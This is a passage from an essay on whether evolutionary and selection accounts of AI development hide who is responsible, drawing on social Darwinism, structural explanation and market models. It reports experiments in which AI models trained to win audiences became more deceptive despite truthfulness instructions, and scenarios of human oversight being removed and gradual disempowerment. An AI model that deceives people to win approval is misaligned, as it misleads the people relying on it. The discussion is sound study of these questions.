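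Bryson says the responsibility is of a different kind, which leaves room for some responsibility towards natural processes too. Nobody is to blame for heavy rain, but a town council can be to blame for neglecting its flood defences, and it has a duty to repair them even if a previous council neglected them. Critics who say that nobody answers for nature are therefore right only about backward-looking responsibility for the natural event itself. People can still be to blame for failing to prepare for it, and they still have a forward-looking responsibility to prepare.

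This weakens the critique of Hendrycks, who holds that people have a duty to counteract natural selection, but hardly weakens the critique of Saucet. He moved from "this is evolution" to "we cannot go against it", and so assumed that nobody can interfere with a natural process. Eveleth answers that governments do interfere in industry, for example by restricting biological weapons, requiring companies to test drugs before selling them, and deciding where anyone may drill for oil or build a nuclear power plant. She adds that if technology followed natural laws, fraudulent start-ups such as the blood-testing company Theranos would also be natural and necessary.

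In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago defines the title term as the belief that technological development is "preordained beyond human control, leaving you blameless for your actions". The name refers to John Calvin, the Protestant reformer who taught that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. Drago mainly criticizes the Mechanize essay, arguing that it uses inevitability to excuse people who speed up harmful technologies.

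Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will be good for people. In Austin's terms, this is an attempt to justify their work, not to excuse themselves from blame for it. An engineer who expects automation to do more harm than good can still take the job, reasoning that somebody else will build it anyway. This is the replacement excuse, and Drago's charge fits that engineer better than it fits the founders.

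### Who gains

Drago also explains why Mechanize would want people to believe in inevitability. He argues that the AI industry lacks talented people more than it lacks money. As evidence, he cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to one researcher, who refused it. The company then reportedly added another five hundred million. If skilled people are that scarce, Mechanize needs some of them to think that refusing is pointless. Drago has his own interest, since he co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs and urges talented people to build tools that assist workers.

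He adds that anyone who truly believed a cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it, and that Calvin and Karl Marx behaved as if their own doctrines were wrong. This doesn't follow, because a person can be sure that something will happen eventually and still work to make it happen sooner, which is all that Barnett and colleagues say they are doing.

In his reply to the Mechanize essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit guessed that people who stake their careers, fortunes and status on making human labour worthless will work hard not to see that they have a choice. On this account, the people who benefit from believing they have no choice convince themselves of it, so they need not be lying. Kulveit also takes impersonal forces seriously. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and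 the state as AI replaces them, even if no AI seizes power.

The order of events only partly fits Kulveit's explanation. About two years before the essay, Barnett was already predicting that AI would come to do nearly all work, so his stake in Mechanize cannot have first led him to expect this. It could still have affected how he evaluates that future. He had also predicted that people would lose control as AI systems' values drifted, and he called that outcome very bad, whereas the essay recommends going faster. Barnett has replied that his views changed less than this suggests. He says that he objects to AI taking power by force, but much less to AI gaining it through legal rights and voluntary trade.

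Other critics suspect that AI companies benefit even from frightening predictions. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are building the systems they warn about, and argues that such talk turns pressing questions of corporate accountability into abstract ones. Angela Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both fail to address the real questions of responsibility. A selection account of catastrophe is one of the abstract warnings these pieces have in mind, or at least closely resembles them, though neither piece is about evolution.

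Voters, like companies, may find it comfortable to leave themselves out of accounts of AI development. If they think nobody can control AI, they have no reason to study proposals for controlling it. In a passage that The New Atlantis reproduces, Leo Marx writes that technology "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations" and makes people feel more politically powerless.

According to Eveleth, some technologists attribute the decision to customers, saying that companies merely respond to "natural selection" by the people who buy their products. Eveleth replies that many customers cannot refuse. Small businesses find it nearly impossible to leave Facebook or Amazon, and employers require their staff to use Zoom or Slack. When an employer chooses Slack for its staff, "selection" misdescribes who had the choice, and the company that sells Slack can still count each employee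 as a satisfied user.

The claim about gain is strongest for Saucet and Mechanize, who use ideas about evolution to defend what they sell. It is much weaker for Hendrycks, who wants companies to be legally liable for harms they could have prevented. Companies could quote his bleaker sentences in their defence, but they would have to ignore his recommendations.

### Evolutionary defences of business in the Gilded Age

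American businessmen had used similar arguments more than a century earlier. During the Gilded Age, roughly the last three decades of the nineteenth century, a few industrialists built railway, steel and oil companies of unprecedented size. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie defended the resulting inequality in an 1889 essay, "Wealth". He admitted that the law of competition could be hard on individuals, but thought it best for the human race because it ensured "the survival of the fittest in every department". He also wrote that the law "is here; we cannot evade it". The Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner later called millionaires "a product of natural selection".

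In *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), the historian Richard Hofstadter presented such statements as part of a broad pattern. On his account, conservatives drew on Darwin, and even more on the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, for a scientific reason to leave business alone. If competition was a law of nature, reformers who tried to soften it were meddling with something they did not understand.

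Robert Bannister disputed this in *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth in Anglo-American Social Thought* (1979). He found that defenders of business seldom appealed to natural selection and relied far more on older ideas about hard work, religion and free markets. He argued that reformers did much to create the impression that businessmen were Darwinists, because "social Darwinist" was a damaging label for an opponent. Hofstadter's evidence included a remark, which he attributed to the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, that the growth of a large business is merely a survival of the fittest. Later scholars traced the remark to Rockefeller's son.

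The historians disagree about how common these defences were. Nobody doubts that Carnegie and Sumner wrote what they did, so the precedent shows that powerful people have presented their position as the result of natural law. It is much weaker evidence that businesses usually defend themselves this way. Critics of AI companies could make the mistake Bannister found in Hofstadter, by collecting a few striking quotations and attributing the attitude to a whole industry. Eveleth reports that she constantly hears technologists appeal to evolution, which is useful testimony but doesn't establish how common the appeal is. Barkett's two essays rely on stories of progress and hardly draw on Darwin at all.

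Carnegie's essay also shows that someone can treat competition as a law of nature and still accept some responsibility. He used most of it to argue that rich men have a duty to give away their fortunes during their lifetimes, and he went on to give away most of his own. He did not think he owed anyone an apology for how he had become rich, or that his workers had a claim to higher wages instead of libraries. His view of competition thus left him with a forward-looking responsibility, but he could set its terms himself.

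### One sentence rewritten

Critics could ask evolutionary writers to name the people who make the decisions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, for example, Hendrycks tells a story about delegation in which people stop checking the AI's work. He writes that "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency", and critics could ask him to specify who would remove it.

A version with named actors might read: "To cut costs, chief executives will dismiss the employees who check the AI's work once those employees have gone months without making a correction."

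The new sentence raises many more questions. Did the executives find out whether the AI had made no errors, or had the checkers just stopped looking closely? Who keeps the money saved? A regulator or court would know whose decision to examine. The prediction is also easier to test, because a researcher could count the companies that had dismissed their checkers and ask why. Hendrycks's phrase "in the name of efficiency" does not commit him to saying that the change was efficient.

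But the new sentence covers fewer cases. Hendrycks was writing about countries as well as companies, and a general who stops reviewing an AI system's choice of targets is not cutting costs. Oversight can also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. If the checkers are busy and the AI is usually right, they may approve its work unread for years while they are still employed to check it. The new sentence would then be false, and a reader who believed it would look for a decision that nobody made. The reader might also conclude that better executives would solve the problem, when Hendrycks's point is that their rivals would put them under the same pressure.

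A longer version can include both the people who decide and the competitive pressure on them: "Chief executives who dismiss the checkers will cut their costs, and rivals who keep theirs will lose customers." Hendrycks writes like this in the same part of the paper when he predicts that "corporations and governments" will choose the most effective AI agents because they want to outdo their competitors. He also expects "some less responsible corporations" to tell their AI only to avoid getting caught breaking the law, which is a moral judgement about particular companies. A selection account doesn't have to leave out who acts, so critics can ask writers to name the people who decide without asking them to give up the theory.

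Evolutionary language can obscure an actor's responsibility even when it names the actor. To show that selection works outside biology, Hendrycks describes how the web browsers Netscape and Internet Explorer died out while Chrome spread. He mentions that Microsoft required people to use Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented them from removing it, and says that this monopoly gave the browser "an environmental advantage". In 2001 a US appeals court held that Microsoft had broken antitrust law, partly by making the browser difficult to remove. The word "environmental" leaves out that Microsoft created this part of the environment illegally, to harm a competitor. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such wording makes readers blame the company less.

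### Motives, and why many people decide alike

Defenders of evolutionary accounts can reply that having a motive to believe a claim does not make the claim false. Barnett and colleagues rest their case on public evidence, which anyone can check without trusting Mechanize. Drago accepts this point in practice, because he not only accuses the company of needing recruits but also disputes its history, with examples such as the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but not on carts.

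The reply does not refute my numbered version of the critique, because its four premises don't include the claim that selection accounts are false. Together, the premises imply that these accounts are convenient for certain people, who may therefore repeat them too readily and examine them too little. The reply does succeed against critics who go further, such as Eveleth, who ends by declaring that the "natural evolution of technology" was never a thing. The self-interest of the people who appeal to this idea could not establish that it is false.

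A second reply is that naming a decision-maker does not explain why many people make the same decision. Saucet told Eveleth that everybody was doing what he did. If he was right, his character may explain why he sold this system, but not why others sold similar ones. To explain that, we would need to know what the sellers had in common, such as customers who wanted proof that students were paying attention, or investors who had made the same bet.

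Barkett's own findings support this reply. Altman and Amodei lead rival companies, write in very different styles and have commercial reasons to sound unlike each other, but he finds the same rhetorical structure in both their essays. He concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from their companies' position. This explanation is structural, meaning it would also apply to other people in the same position, and Barkett offers it even though he criticizes the way these executives describe the future. He says that the contradictions he finds in Amodei's essay are not evidence of bad faith. He also allows that imitation or shared market pressures may account for some of the similarity.

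Similar decisions don't prove competitive pressure, because people also decide alike when they copy one another, answer to the same investors or have all heard that the outcome is inevitable. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know what each decision-maker knew, feared and considered doing instead, which is impossible if those people are unnamed. This work would be daunting in insurance, which has hundreds of companies, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI.

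## The reply that selection shows pressures on whoever holds the position

Defenders of evolutionary accounts can concede much of the critics' case. The insurer's directors did vote to end review, and a court might well want to know who they were. But if a different board would have voted the same way on the same figures, the directors' characters explain less of the decision than they seem to.

This makes a selection account a structural explanation, like the one Barkett offers for the similarity between the two executives' essays. It points to an actor's position and the constraints on that position.

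### Two questions about one decision

In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015), the philosopher Sally Haslanger uses an example that Alan Garfinkel devised in 1981. A teacher announces before the final exam that a class of fifty will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. The quality of her paper would explain her grade in most classes, but not in this one, because only one student could get an A, however many wrote original and thoughtful papers. Mary got it because her paper was the best.

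Without a curve, three possible grades for each of fifty students allow 3^50 combinations, or about 7 × 10^23. The curve allows 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!), or about 3 × 10^15. By setting the curve before the students started writing, the teacher ruled out all but about one in every 230 million combinations.

Garfinkel treated explanations as answers to questions, and a "why" question usually contains an unspoken contrast. Comparing Mary's paper with Bob's can explain why she got the A rather than him, but it can't explain why only one student got an A. That was because of the grading curve, not anything about Mary.

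People can ask two such questions about the insurer. One is why this particular firm cut review. Comparing it with a similar insurer that kept its reviewers may show that its board had smaller reserves, a persuasive finance director or no interest in the error rate. The other is why leading firms cut review, whoever runs them. Here the comparison is with an industry in which reviewers keep their jobs, and the explanation may be that customers leave for cheaper premiums and nobody makes insurers pay for wrongful refusals. Both explanations can be true, and the observer who named the board and the observer who pointed to competition may have been answering different questions.

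Haslanger applies the idea to a couple, Lisa and Larry, who have equal talents and no prejudices about who should look after children. They have a baby and cannot afford childcare, and women in their area earn on average 75 per cent of what men do. Lisa gives up her job. Her decision caused her to leave, but a woman with a very different personality would probably have made the same decision. Employers who see many women leave become less willing to give women demanding jobs, which maintains the pay gap for the next couple. Insurers could face a similar loop, since each one that drops its reviewers makes it more expensive for the others to keep theirs.

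Haslanger writes that Lisa, as an individual, could have left Larry and the baby, although as a mother and wife within that system she did not have that option. A structural explanation therefore doesn't imply that the person couldn't have acted differently, and it leaves open whether the pressure excuses them.

A selection account also doesn't have to replace explanations that mention individuals. Haslanger borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a man called Clyde stands up as the Queen enters the room. Her entrance explains why he stood at that moment, and the etiquette for royal subjects explains why he stood instead of clapping. Similarly, a bad quarter may explain why the insurer's board voted in March, while how insurers compete explains why a bad quarter led it to cut review. Defenders of selection accounts don't need the stronger position, described in the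 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, that social scientists should give up individual-level explanations altogether.

Valerie Soon, in her survey *Social structural explanation*, distinguishes two ways a position can matter. It can shape what its occupants think, as when executives who constantly hear that human review is obsolete come to believe it. Or it can lead to the same result whatever they think. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit illustrate the second with a closed flask that cracks when the water inside boils. Particular molecules break the glass, but heating the closed flask more or less guarantees that some molecules will.

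The difference affects what would restore review. A good argument might persuade directors to bring it back if they cut it only because they believed everyone would have to. But if the market works like the flask, directors who rejected that belief and kept review would lose their customers anyway. The defence is strongest where there is evidence of this second kind of pressure.

### Markets that select without anyone's intention

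Economists have used this form of explanation for a long time. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the standard assumption that firms maximize their profits. Any action a firm could take has a range of possible results, so nobody can know in advance which action will earn the most. Alchian thought economists could do without the assumption, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever they were trying to do.

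He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the drivers planned it. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no driver has changed route.

Alchian's predictions are about the whole population of firms. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happened to employ fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive and the industry comes to use less labour. The researcher could never discover why from the interviews alone. For the same reason, a list of the executives who cut review, with their motives, may not explain why review became rare.

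Alchian accepted that people act on purpose. After describing a market without foresight, he added managers who experiment and managers who copy whatever seems to have worked for others. He regarded imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. He also noticed that copying spares managers from making a real decision, and that an innovation that goes wrong becomes "inexcusable". This may describe the insurer's board better than the story about petrol does, because directors can defend a failure more easily when the whole industry fails with them.

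Alchian also warned against inferring from a firm's success that its methods caused it. He borrowed the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins, with each pair stopping once they are level again. He reported that at one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, by chance alone. Similarly, if three careless AI companies grew quickly, this would be poor evidence that carelessness had helped them.

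### A market in which no firm changes its policy

Some invented figures show how a whole market can become careless while every firm in it behaves as it always has. Careless firms start with 10 per cent of the market and grow by 20 per cent in each period. Careful firms have the other 90 per cent and grow by 10 per cent. After t periods, the ratio of careless to careful business is

(0.10 / 0.90) × (1.20 / 1.10)^t

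The two are equal when t = ln 9 / ln(1.20 / 1.10), or about 25.3, so careless firms pass half the market after about 25 periods. By then the careful firms have grown to nearly eleven times their original size but lost their majority, even though nobody at any firm has decided to be less careful.

If a regulator imposes a penalty that reduces careless firms' growth by ten percentage points, both groups grow at 10 per cent and the shift stops. Other penalties have the following effects on the careless firms' market share.

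| Penalty on careless firms' growth | After 10 periods | After 25 periods | After 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 49% | 90% |
| 5 points | 15% | 25% | 51% |
| 10 points | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 15 points | 7% | 3% | 1% |

This is a good answer to the charge that selection accounts hide the people who decide, because the example shows both the pressure and who could remove it. A careful firm cannot slow its rivals by staying careful, but a regulator can, and so could large customers who refused to buy from careless firms. Even a penalty half the necessary size would delay the point at which careless firms become the majority by about 24 periods.

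The example leaves out copying, which can make the shift much faster. If one-twentieth of the careful business switched to careless methods at the start of each period, careless firms' share of the market would pass half in the eighth period. The ten-point penalty would remove the reason to copy for managers who wanted to grow, but managers who were following a fashion might continue, and the careless share would then pass half in the twelfth period. If a regulator equalized growth and carelessness still spread, the regulator would learn that lost business was not the main cause.

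### Competition between states

Dafoe applies similar reasoning to whole societies in a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. A familiar saying in the history of technology is that technology merely opens a door and does not force people to do anything. On 80,000 Hours, Dafoe accepted this and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". When a technology first appears, many groups can ignore it or use it as they like. Once one group gains an advantage by using it, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

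The theory is meant to hold over large areas and long periods, and it leaves much local choice. A town could do without a railway for decades, and a country could decide who owned its railways and what tickets cost. A continent of rival states going without railways for a century is much harder to imagine. Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a more general account of selection, in which people's ideas and interests can also determine which technologies survive.

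Some critics think such theories deprive citizens of agency. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of what is possible, and should put their effort where it will have a large and lasting effect. In the invented market, for example, campaigners would achieve more by securing the ten-point penalty than by persuading one careless firm to reform.

Historical evidence supports part of Dafoe's theory. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) try to explain why many countries adopt many new technologies quickly in some periods but not in others. They note that established industries threatened by new technologies lobby governments to keep them out, often successfully. They argue that leaders overcome this resistance when they fear falling behind rivals abroad. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union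 was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or go under.

To test this, they examined twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few states held most of it. They also found a link between government policies that promoted technology and worries about foreign competition. Since the countries had very different rulers, the pattern is hard to explain by the character of particular leaders. The pattern also shows that competitive pressure between states varies.

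But Milner and Solstad set out to explain worldwide waves of adoption and leave aside why one country adopts faster than another. They also measured how much countries used a technology, not how carefully they used it. A government that fears its neighbours may build railways quickly and still insist on good signals and brakes. Their findings therefore give more support to the claim that rivalry pushes states to adopt AI than to the claim that it pushes them to neglect safety.

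### Two experiments with AI systems

Researchers have also tested, in two simulated settings, whether competition changes how AI systems behave in ways that nobody intended.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small AI models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each product, and twenty simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. A different AI system checked the results for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to remain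 truthful.

In nine of ten checks, five on each of the two models, the problem became more common after training. One trained model advertised a case for a Garmin watch as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 per cent under the simpler training, but only from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of pitches, or about one more in every 200. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent when the model also learned from comments. The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but in the detailed results the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2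 per cent, so the mismatch does not affect the conclusion.

Two results fit the idea of a bargain poorly. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the rate of disinformation in them fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, so a model's posts can become more popular without containing more falsehoods. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest, but under the simpler training they beat the untrained model's pitches only 50.08 per cent of the time, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no extra sales.

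Human judges preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which suggests that the gains were not limited to simulated customers. But the competitors in training were two drafts by the same model, and no customer received the watch case and found out what it was made of. El and Zou also compared the trained models with untrained ones, so they cannot separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of further training itself.

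*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that addresses this kind of problem, and its experiment is much closer to Alchian's travellers. Each population had twenty AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, all twenty agents had to do the same calculation, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

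Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but an agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The researchers replaced agents that went bankrupt, giving each new agent a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. They never told the agents how the market worked or whether their answers were correct, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

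After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the market with fines and fallen from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for tokens. The model does better at long sums when it writes out the steps, so instructions that discouraged writing saved money but made the answers less accurate. Successful agents in the market that charged for tokens had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", although nobody had rewarded wrong answers and no agent had tried to save money.

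Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and reworded the instructions of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. Rewording may therefore improve accuracy by itself, and could account for about half of the rise in the market with fines. It cannot account for the collapse in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy fell.

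The collapse happened under severe pressure. Agents charged 100 units for an answer and paid one unit per token, so they had to answer in 100 tokens to break even. The average answer in the first round took 309. A typical agent would have lost about 209 units a round and gone bankrupt in the fifth. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Pilgrim and colleagues set both prices. The same model became reliable or nearly useless depending on the payment rule, and this is what defenders mean when they say that changing the rules can change the outcome.

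Pilgrim and colleagues add that inaccurate agents would probably do worse where customers check the work. But customers often can't or don't check it. People buying health insurance, for instance, seldom know how often a company refuses valid claims.

The two experiments support different parts of the defence. In El and Zou's experiment, an AI system becomes less honest as it learns from an audience, although nobody asked it to lie. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, no agent learns, but the population changes because copies of some agents replace others. Neither experiment included managers who could see what was happening and object. An employee of a real company could read the instruction "Silence is mandatory" and delete it. The experiments show that harmful conduct can spread without anyone intending it, but not that people who notice it could not stop it.

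### Where the explanation is weak

Explaining behaviour by position works best where the position leaves little room for choice. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarizes an argument that the interests that go with a social position can explain people's behaviour when the position strongly constrains them. A wheat farmer competing with thousands of others cannot charge more than the market price, whatever her personality. A company with three rivals and patient investors has more options, and its leaders' beliefs may explain much more of what it does.

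The number of actors also matters because predictions based on selection are less reliable when there are few of them. Alchian needed a crowd of travellers so that some would happen to take the road with petrol. If only four had left Chicago, they might all have run out of petrol, and the economist's prediction would have failed. With so few companies at the frontier of AI, one founder's convictions or one lucky product could alter the whole industry, and any general pattern would rest on very few cases. The companies could also negotiate with one another, which thousands of farmers could not do. Finding out how much freedom they have had in practice requires looking at their history.

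The explanation also requires a real penalty for refusing. Alchian insisted that a firm survives by making a profit, even if that profit is not the largest possible. In the invented market, the careful firms keep growing by 10 per cent a period, so nothing in the example would put them out of business. An executive who says that competition forced her to cut review needs to show that keeping it would have brought losses, or that somebody, such as her investors, would have punished her for smaller gains.

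Talk of "leading firms" can conceal this gap. Suppose that insurers with human reviewers always grow more slowly and drop out of the top five. Then every leading insurer will have ended human review, whoever runs it. Yet an insurer could have kept its reviewers, made a steady profit and come eighth. The structural explanation is correct about what it takes to lead, but a firm might not need to lead.

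Finally, Eveleth's point about lobbying is a problem for structural explanations too, since they usually take the rules of competition as given. Mary's class had only one A because a teacher decided to give only one. Haslanger points out that once we have identified a structure, we can ask why it exists and not another. Soon's survey describes the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwó's proposal that we explain social problems by looking at who sets the agenda and so changes other people's incentives.

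Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Those lobbies mostly protected old industries from new technology, but companies that sell new technology can lobby too. Suppose the careless firms in the invented market face the ten-point penalty and give up one point of growth to pay for lobbyists, who persuade the government to halve the penalty. The careless firms now grow by 14 per cent and the careful firms by 10, so the careless firms pass half the market after about 62 periods, which they would never have done under the full penalty. An economist who took the five-point penalty as given would predict this shift correctly but leave out the people who paid to have the penalty halved.

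## Does selection make an outcome inevitable?

In the invented market, careless firms took over or dwindled depending on a penalty that a regulator could set. Selection can therefore explain an outcome that was not inevitable. Barnett and colleagues nevertheless draw on evolution to argue that full automation will come regardless of what people choose. Biologists have long disagreed about whether evolution had to turn out as it did.

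### Replaying evolution

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the disagreement famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing it and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, a study of bacteria, quotes his prediction that any replay "would lead evolution down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Gould accepted that natural selection adapts organisms to their surroundings, but he thought each step in evolution depended on earlier steps, so a different step would have led to a different result. He called this dependence contingency.

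Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". His evidence is convergence. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved into species that burrow, live in trees or live in torrents. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend. Some other Triassic reptiles evolved to look so much like dinosaurs that palaeontologists mistook their remains for those of dinosaurs.

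These cases show that selection can produce similar results repeatedly. They are weaker evidence about the history of life as a whole, because the repeated runs started with so much in common. Theropods already walked on two legs, and Conway Morris himself calls this vital preparation for flight. He replies that theropod-like bodies also evolved more than once, but those reptiles shared ancestry too.

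The biologist Richard Lenski has come closest to an actual replay of evolution. In February 1988 he put 12 identical populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, into flasks with a little glucose. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 75 days they freeze a sample, so they can later revive the old bacteria and rerun evolution from that date.

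Lenski had expected part of what happened, which was that the bacteria became better at growing in the flasks, quickly at first and then more slowly. In a related experiment, his group took one strain from each of the 12 populations, founded three new populations from each strain and switched all 36 to a new food. They reported in 1995 that the populations ended up about equally fit, whatever their history. Cell size, which had less to do with fitness, depended more on history and chance.

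The best-known result was much less predictable. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use for growth when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, one population evolved the ability to do so, and its citrate users soon dominated the flask. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that no other population had evolved this ability after 30 years. Zachary Blount, then Lenski's student, restarted thousands of populations from frozen samples of different ages. Citrate use evolved again more readily from later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely.

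Both sides can use this result. It fits Gould's view, since 12 identical populations in identical flasks evolved differently. Conway Morris accepts that the contingency was genuine but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can already use citrate. The long wait for this extremely rare innovation also depended on the set-up, since the same innovation was routine in another environment. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, defend earlier work in which their laboratory gave *E. coli* citrate and little or nothing else to eat. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some of them in as few as 12 generations.

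Gould and Conway Morris both accepted natural selection, so the theory can't settle their argument. We can use Lewontin's conditions to judge when to expect a population to change, but not to predict which variants will arise or how long the environment will keep favouring them. Darwinism therefore doesn't imply that any particular outcome is inevitable, but it doesn't imply that outcomes are unpredictable either. Orgogozo (2015) concludes in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* that some predictability emerges over long periods even though individual mutations are random.

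Technology differs from bacteria in two ways that have opposite effects on how likely an outcome is. Engineers search for useful variants deliberately, so a profitable invention may appear much sooner than a random mutation would. But people can deliberately change the conditions under which inventions succeed, which bacteria in a flask cannot do.

### "Someone will do it" and "each actor must"

Even strong convergence would not fully support Barnett and colleagues' argument. Vertebrates and cephalopods both evolved camera-like eyes, and perhaps some animal was bound to, but it doesn't follow that any particular animal was. Insects see well enough to flourish without such eyes. Drago makes a similar point when he says that birds can fly and he can't.

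People who call an AI outcome inevitable can likewise mean that someone will bring it about, or that each actor must. Suppose n actors decide independently, and each has a probability p of doing something. The chance that at least one does it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 41 per cent with five actors and 99.5 per cent with fifty. Yet each of the fifty has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and on average 45 of them will.

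| Chance that each actor does it | At least one of five | At least one of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |
| 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% |

Governments can reduce the number of actors able to build the technology by controlling scarce equipment, and they can reduce the chance that each one goes ahead by penalising those that do. Publishing a complete design increases the number of capable actors. In the table, reducing the number of actors from fifty to five lowers the chance that someone builds the technology about as much as reducing each actor's chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

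The case for inevitability grows stronger over longer periods. If each of five actors has a 10 per cent chance per year of developing a technology, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one will do so within ten years. Restraint has to succeed every year because it fails if the technology arrives even once. Lowering the annual chance can still delay the technology, however. With five actors, the average wait is about two and a half years if each has a 10 per cent chance per year, and about twenty years if each has a 1 per cent chance.

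Real actors also watch one another, so their decisions are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that governments agree on a fully effective ban, and that without one, each actor's chance of going ahead rises to 20 per cent. Each actor's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of fifty goes ahead falls from 99.5 per cent to about 50 per cent, because a ban restrains all of them at once. Rivalry can also link decisions, since a company may go ahead because it thinks a competitor is about to.

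How much "at least one" matters depends on how many actors it takes to do the harm. A single laboratory that released a self-copying AI program could endanger everyone. Human review would end across the insurance industry only if most insurers dropped it. If each of fifty insurers had an independent 10 per cent chance of dropping it, the chance that at least half would is about one in a trillion. Someone who predicts the industry-wide outcome therefore has to show that competition makes nearly every insurer much more likely to drop human review, not just that one of them is sure to.

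### Inventions that arrived anyway

Barnett and colleagues support their view with inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany separately developed jet engines in the late 1930s. The essay quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that independent multiple discovery was the dominant pattern in science and that single discoveries needed explaining.

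These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would probably have sold one. But both inventors in each pair worked in industrial societies, drew on much the same science and could hope for similar customers, so the pairs can't show what would have happened if governments or customers had wanted something else. The sample also leaves out devices that nobody thought of, because there are no patents for them.

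Attempts to stop a technology are a harder test. Barnett and colleagues point first to nuclear weapons. Nine of the world's nearly two hundred countries have them today, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. This history supports the claim that someone will build such a powerful weapon, but counts against the claim that every country must.

Encryption fits their argument better. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials read encrypted messages. The essay reports that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

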